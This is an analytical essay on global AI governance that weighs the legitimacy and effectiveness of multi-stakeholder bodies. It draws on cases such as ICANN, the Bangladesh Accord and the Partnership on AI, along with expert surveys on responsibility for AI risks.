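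Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) doubt that countries will create a strong central body soon. In *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward*, they blame competition between states and poorly functioning international institutions, and recommend strengthening the loose set of institutions that already exists. *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* (2025), a Brookings Institution report, also favors a network. At a Brookings meeting in July 2026, one speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, which is similar to the orchestration that Abbott and Snidal want from states. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, and companies may prefer a network to a strong regulator, but the political obstacles to a central body are real.

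A network suits research and testing, where researchers using different methods can catch one another's mistakes. It suits minimum safety standards less well, because everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest standards. Some common rules don't need a central body. California and New York have coordinated how they define an AI incident, although each enforces its own law. Countries could do the same. Without a shared definition, nobody will be able to tell whether incidents are becoming more common or some governments are just counting more of them.

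## Who gets a say, and do multi-stakeholder bodies work?

A shared definition of an AI incident needs engineers, because they know how models fail. But the definition also determines whose harm is counted, and engineers have no special right to decide that. If it covers only deaths and large financial losses, the statistics will leave out a tenant who loses a flat because of a faulty model.

There are therefore two reasons to involve more parties in governing AI. The first is competence, because some parties know or can do things that the others can't. The second is legitimacy, because the decisions affect people who have no part in making them. If a government can hire people with the same skills, the first reason no longer applies, but there would still be a reason to include the people affected, even if they had no expertise to offer.

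The two reasons also favour different people. A chip designer at Nvidia would be included for their competence, and a call-centre worker in Manila, who may lose their job to a model, for the sake of legitimacy. Multi-stakeholder bodies tend to offer both the same kind of seat, which makes the seat's purpose unclear.

### The argument from legitimacy

Premise by premise, the argument from legitimacy runs:

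1. Decisions about transformative AI seriously affect nearly everyone.
2. People whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it, directly or through someone who represents them.
3. Many of the people whom AI affects now have no such say.
4. Seats for companies, researchers and civil society would give them one.

Few people dispute the first premise, since transformative AI by definition changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) starts from this premise and concludes that AI should arguably be under democratic control.

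The second premise is what political theorists call the all-affected principle, and it needs a limit. A new bakery affects the owner of the bakery next door, but hardly anyone thinks that owner should vote on whether it opens. Defenders usually confine the principle to serious effects on basic interests, or give people a say in proportion to what they have at stake. Either version covers a technology that might cause a disaster.

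A defender of state-led governance can respond to the third premise by saying that elected governments already represent the people affected. British voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, and their government appoints the officials who negotiate abroad. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept this kind of indirect authority, and one of their examples is the European Commission, whose members are appointed by elected governments.

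This defence works best for citizens of a democracy that has power over the developer, and most people aren't in that position. In June 2026, Anthropic suddenly shut down its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after the US government told it to suspend access for non-US nationals, according to The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body*. Users in India or Germany couldn't vote out the officials who gave that order, and billions of people can't vote out their own governments either.

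Still, the natural way to give a German user more say is to give the German government more influence, perhaps through a treaty. That would be multilateral governance, which doesn't require including campaign groups. The case for including groups other than governments is strongest for people whose own governments don't represent them.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Erman and Furendal point out that nobody has authorised a technology company to make decisions on other people's behalf. A company that joins a regulatory process represents only itself. Shareholders elect its board and customers can leave, but neither fact gives it a public mandate. It can still promote democratic values, for example by publishing its test results, but doing so doesn't give it the right to decide for others.

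Campaign groups have the same problem, but in their case states can remedy it by giving them a mandate. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor compliance with the laws of war. A treaty on AI could do the same for an evaluator or a human rights group. Without a mandate, *Democratising AI* (2023) warns, the participants have mostly selected themselves, and what they produce may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

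Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose giving people more power over AI uses that carry more risk. Low-risk uses would need only public hearings, medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and similar forums, and affected groups would have binding powers, including vetoes, over high-risk uses. They acknowledge that it's unclear how to identify legitimate representatives of a community. This problem is most serious for high-risk uses, because a group with a doubtful mandate can do much more damage with a veto than at a hearing.

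The argument from legitimacy therefore supports giving a say to people whom current arrangements leave out, but not giving a seat to a company. A company's claim to take part rests on its competence, which is a good reason to ask it questions, or to compel it to answer them, but not to give it a vote.

### Whom the public trusts

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 47 per cent did not.

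Americans trust companies with AI only slightly more than they trust the government. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. AI experts were almost as sceptical, at 53 and 55 per cent. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI than in governments or technology companies. The question did not cover governing AI.

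None of these answers settles whether governments or companies should govern AI. People who distrust both have some reason to want each to check the other, but they could distrust a joint body because they distrust all its members. People may also trust a university to test a model without wanting it to decide whether the model goes on sale.

### States against stakeholders

Governments have argued for more than 20 years about who should have a say in governing technology, mostly the internet. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, they agreed that governments, companies and civil society would all take part in governing the internet "in their respective roles", which left open what those roles were. In Dubai in 2012, 89 countries signed a telecommunications treaty and 55 refused, many because they feared it would extend government control over the internet.

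Supporters of multilateral control base their case on the equality of states. A poor country has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as a rich one, whereas open meetings favour whoever can afford to attend, and many of the companies that attend are American. Global Partners Digital reported concern among members of the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, that governments and businesses in the Global North increasingly shape decisions affecting everyone else.

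Supporters of the multi-stakeholder model, including the European Union, reply that engineers keep the internet running and that campaigners expose censorship. A government that jails its critics is also a poor judge of what those critics want from the internet. Both sides' objections have merit, because an unelected government may represent its citizens no better than an unelected campaign group does.

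The General Assembly returned to the dispute in December 2025, when it finished a 20-year review of the summit's results. A late draft published by the UN's department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA, 2025) welcomed contributions from companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities, but only governments adopted the text. The text made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion open to all these groups, permanent.

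Both camps then described the result as favouring their side. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Rosas (2025), writing for the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the multi-stakeholder model, called the decision a significant victory. RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, summarised the same document as favouring a multilateral approach. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*, the Group of 77 thought the text too weak, partly because it gave governments no larger role.

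In AI diplomacy, states have mostly kept control of decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined international initiatives up to mid-2025 and concluded that many kinds of organisation take part, but states decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out. But a few private companies decide what AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, points out.

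The internet is therefore an imperfect precedent for AI, because disputes over internet governance concern institutions that already run part of the network. Diplomats and campaigners can argue about seats at the UN, but neither group has much control over the next AI model.

### A study of 40 initiatives

Multi-stakeholder bodies in other industries have a longer record. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights in areas such as farm labour, mining and online privacy. More than 10,000 companies took part, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, had spent a decade interviewing hundreds of people, observing meetings and reading more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures. It concluded that such initiatives had failed to protect people's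 rights.

Unequal power was part of the explanation. Among initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 per cent included both industry and civil society, but only 13 per cent included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority. Civil society groups had less money than companies, often disagreed with one another, and usually needed companies' support to change anything important.

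Enforcement was also weak. Most of the initiatives didn't require unannounced inspections. Of the 18 that could discipline their members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Almost a third of all the initiatives had no complaints procedure, and only seven of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of individual complaints. Only one of eight prominent supply-chain schemes required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

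A scheme of this kind can be worse than having none if people rely on it, because a buyer who sees a safety certificate has less reason to send an inspector. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose Press Kit FAQ* describes a garment factory in Pakistan where a fire killed nearly 300 workers three weeks after Social Accountability International, one of the 40 initiatives, certified the factory as safe.

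MSI Integrity thought the initiatives helped companies and campaigners learn from each other, build trust and try out new ideas. They could also improve conditions when companies wanted to change, but could do little otherwise. MSI Integrity therefore recommended treating such a body as a sign of a gap in the law that regulation should fill.

The study has limits. Its comparisons rely heavily on written policies and public materials, which may miss what happens in practice. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets* records that the organisation invited all 40 initiatives to check the data and that 21 responded. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect. That reflects very badly on the initiatives' interest in their own results, but it doesn't show that they brought no benefit. Nor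 did the study compare these industries with similar ones that had no such scheme. It covered only one technology initiative, and MSI Integrity had by then decided to promote businesses that workers and communities own and run.

In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or run four of these bodies, replied that they were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, never to replace them. Freeman conceded that their direct effects are hard to demonstrate, since nobody can easily count abuses that didn't happen. This is a fair defence of the founders' intentions, but it gives a government little reason to rely on a similar body for AI.

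### Five bodies with different results

MSI Integrity's 40 initiatives include the Forest Stewardship Council and the Global Network Initiative, but not ICANN, the Bangladesh Accord or the Partnership on AI. These five bodies differ most in what they can do to a company that breaks their rules.

ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, has a board that mostly comes from its technical, business, non-profit and user communities. Governments only advise it, but if they all agree on their advice, the board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject it. Companies that run domains such as .com need a contract with ICANN, which gives it power over them. In 2020 it blocked a private equity firm's $1.1 billion purchase of the registry for .org, which many charities use. California's attorney general had written to ICANN two weeks earlier urging it to do so, which suggests that a private body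 can act more firmly when a state backs it.

ICANN's basic achievement is that an internet address leads to the same place almost everywhere in the world. This is largely a coordination problem, because a company that left the common system would lose most of its visitors. A common safety rule for AI may be harder to maintain, because a developer that ignored it might gain customers.

The Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental, social and business members a third of the votes each, and companies that break its rules can lose their certificates. Evidence on the effects of certification is mixed. Zwerts and colleagues compared seven certified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo with seven uncertified areas nearby. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that camera traps in the certified areas recorded mammals weighing more than 100 kilograms 2.7 times as often. Certified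 companies had closed old logging roads and taken other steps against poaching. But in Mexico, Blackman and colleagues found in 2018 that certification had no clear effect on deforestation.

Clothing brands and trade unions created the Bangladesh Accord in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Each side had half the votes on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and they promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The promise was legally binding, and unions took two brands to arbitration, one of which agreed to pay $2.3 million. By the Accord's own count, factories fixed more than 90 per cent of the hazards found in the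 first inspections.

Some North American retailers set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions had no vote. The Alliance also reported fixing more than 90 per cent of hazards. The two schemes covered some of the same factories, so the Alliance may have benefited from the Accord's work. But both schemes could threaten a factory with the loss of its customers, and the Alliance's record makes it harder to credit the Accord's success to shared control alone.

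The Global Network Initiative asks technology companies to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship. Its members include campaign groups, academics and investors, but not governments, as the University of Denver's Korbel School notes. Independent assessors review the companies, and the board decides whether each is making a good-faith effort. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in 2013 because secrecy laws prevented companies from telling other members about American surveillance. Freeman argued that people may think the initiative protects privacy in general, although it doesn't cover companies' own use of customer data.

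Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Universities, campaign groups and media organisations have since joined, and the partnership has published guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as led by technology companies and notes that such initiatives often write guidelines they can't enforce. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the partnership changed how its member companies behaved.

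| Body | Who decides | What a rule-breaker can lose | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | A board drawn mostly from stakeholder groups | Its contract to run or sell domain names | Addresses work worldwide |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Environmental, social and business members | Its certificate | More large mammals in Central Africa; no clear effect on deforestation in Mexico |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions | Money, for a brand; customers, for a factory | More than 90 per cent of initial hazards fixed, by its own count |
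| Global Network Initiative | Companies, campaign groups, academics and investors | Membership and reputation | Hard to measure |
| Partnership on AI | Companies and non-profits | Little beyond reputation | Published guidance, but little evidence of changed conduct |

### What the more effective bodies share

ICANN and the Accord could both take away something that a company needed. They also had narrow tasks with results that outsiders could check. Anyone can test whether a web address works, and a second engineer can see whether a factory has replaced a locked exit. The Accord's inspectors published what they found, and its worker representatives came from unions, which workers can join and whose leaders they can replace.

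Governments can pressure companies to follow a multi-stakeholder body's rules when the body has no way to penalize them itself. The Korbel School describes an international code of conduct for private security companies. The United States wrote the code's standards into its purchasing rules, so a company that ignored them risked losing government business. In *Assessing the Evidence*, Brockmyer reviewed five initiatives for making governments more open and found it uncertain whether the transparency and participation they offered made governments more accountable, which suggests that publishing information isn't enough.

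Five cases can't show how much each feature matters, especially when they differ in so many other ways. But an AI body without inspections or penalties is unlikely to do better than the Partnership on AI has.

An AI version of the Accord might be an agreement among large customers, such as banks and hospitals, to buy only from developers that pass an independent inspection. It would have less leverage, because clothing brands could choose among thousands of factories, while a bank has only a few frontier developers to choose from. Even the American military went on using Claude after the president ordered agencies to stop. Cloud companies could refuse to supply computing power, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also developers. Inspection would be harder too, because an unsafe model has no defect as easy to see as a locked exit in a factory.

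### Capture and weak compromises

Companies can dominate a shared body without a majority of the votes because they can send more people to every meeting, pay for the research and wait longer for a decision. Two responses are equal voting blocs, which the Forest Stewardship Council uses, and public money for poorer participants. Neither gives a campaign group the same knowledge of an unreleased model as the company that built it. Defenders of shared bodies can fairly reply that companies also lobby governments that act alone, often in private, where other groups can't object.

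Bodies that need everyone's agreement also tend to produce weak rules. Suppose a board is choosing how strict a safety rule should be, from 0 (no rule) to 10. Companies want 2, governments 5 and campaigners 9, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own position. If everyone must agree and failure means no rule, companies will reject anything above 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. Under majority voting, the board would settle on 5, which would beat any other number by two votes to one.

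Now suppose that everyone must agree, but parliament will impose a rule of 6 if the talks fail. Campaigners will refuse anything weaker, and companies and governments will refuse anything stricter, so the result is 6. The threat of a law strengthens the rule more than a change in the voting system would have. It also helps to explain why a voluntary code backed by law, like the EU's, can be stricter than one from the Partnership on AI.

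This example assumes that parliament is willing to pass a law. If companies persuade it that the talks make one unnecessary, the fallback drops to 0 and the companies can hold out again. MSI Integrity worries that governments treat such initiatives as a substitute for regulation, which by this reasoning would also weaken the initiatives themselves.

### Participation without influence

People can attend every session of a meeting without influencing its outcome. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trace this problem through the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. The 2023 Bletchley summit had little civil society involvement. The 2025 Paris summit had a multi-stakeholder steering committee and working groups, but their influence was uneven, and the organisers restricted access to the main summit.

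India opened its February 2026 summit to the public and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Hickok and colleagues ran a side event there for more than 400 experts. But little connected these discussions to the governments' decisions. Civil society wasn't allowed in on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, which welcomed multi-stakeholder cooperation but included no way to track whether anyone kept their voluntary promises.

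The UN's AI for Good Global Commission, launched in Geneva in July 2026, has more than 40 members. Stokel-Walker reports that they include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. The commission's task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, not to regulate it, but people without access might still have had useful advice on how to do that.

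Hickok and Pielemeier, two of the four writers, work for the Global Network Initiative, so they stand to gain if bodies like it get a larger role. They still credit outside groups with helping to put equity and inclusion on the agenda, which counts as some influence. An elected government can also reasonably decline to share a decision with people nobody elected.

The summits could give advice more weight without giving advisers a vote. Hickok and colleagues want a permanent coordinating body, a standard process for handling contributions, and sessions where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. A host could also publish a response to the main recommendations, explaining why it rejected any of them. Campaigners could then see whether they had changed the text.

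### Slowness

Shared decisions take time, and some participants gain from delay. An ICANN working group took from 2016 to 2021 to agree on recommendations for the next round of new domain endings. If a safety rule for AI models took five years, it would come too late.

The Accord was much quicker, with brands beginning to sign it within three weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. Public outrage helped, but unions and campaigners had also been pressing for a binding agreement after earlier fires, and two companies had already accepted a version of it. People who want shared rules for AI could likewise draft an agreement before they have the votes for it, so that it is ready if a serious incident changes governments' minds.

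A body can also separate urgent decisions from lasting ones. The Accord's engineers could order repairs under standards that the members had already agreed, so its committee didn't have to vote on each repair. An AI body could let an inspector order an immediate halt to a dangerous test and let the developer appeal afterwards. Somebody would still need the legal power to enforce the inspector's order.

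### If everyone is responsible

The last objection is that sharing the work lets everyone avoid the blame. Suppose a company tests a model, an evaluator reviews it and a regulator approves it. If the model then causes a disaster, each can blame the other two. *Architecture Without an Architect?* makes a related point when it criticises Maas's book for often saying what "we" should do about AI, because the word hides the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies.

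AI experts don't think responsibility for AI risks is spread evenly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, they considered 24 risks, from fraud to dangerous capabilities, and rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable and how responsible seven groups were.

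For nearly every risk, the median responsibility rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. "Governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, had equally high medians for most risks. Affected members of the public mostly got 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power and data got low ratings for vulnerability and comparatively low ones for responsibility. One participant argued that asking affected people to manage the risk would misplace accountability, since they have neither the power nor the means to do it.

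Saeri and colleagues note that aviation has the same split, because passengers suffer most in a crash while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups. AI has few comparable mechanisms. The experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, and a 12 per cent chance even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The study counted outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

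These are opinions, and the study combined three questions in a single responsibility rating: who should lead, who has the skills, and who contributes to the harm. A developer might get a 5 mainly because it causes a risk, while a government might get the same score mainly because it has a duty to prevent that risk. The experts' views may also differ from the public's. Many of the experts co-wrote the paper. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

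Even so, the answers help separate having a say from having a duty. The people most at risk can have a strong claim to be heard without any obligation to make AI safe. But two groups with primary responsibility can blame each other, so a shared arrangement needs to assign each task to one accountable party. The developer could answer for the accuracy of its test results, the evaluator for its own checks, and the regulator for the decision to allow a release. A court could then hold a developer liable for hiding a failed test even if the regulator had approved the model.
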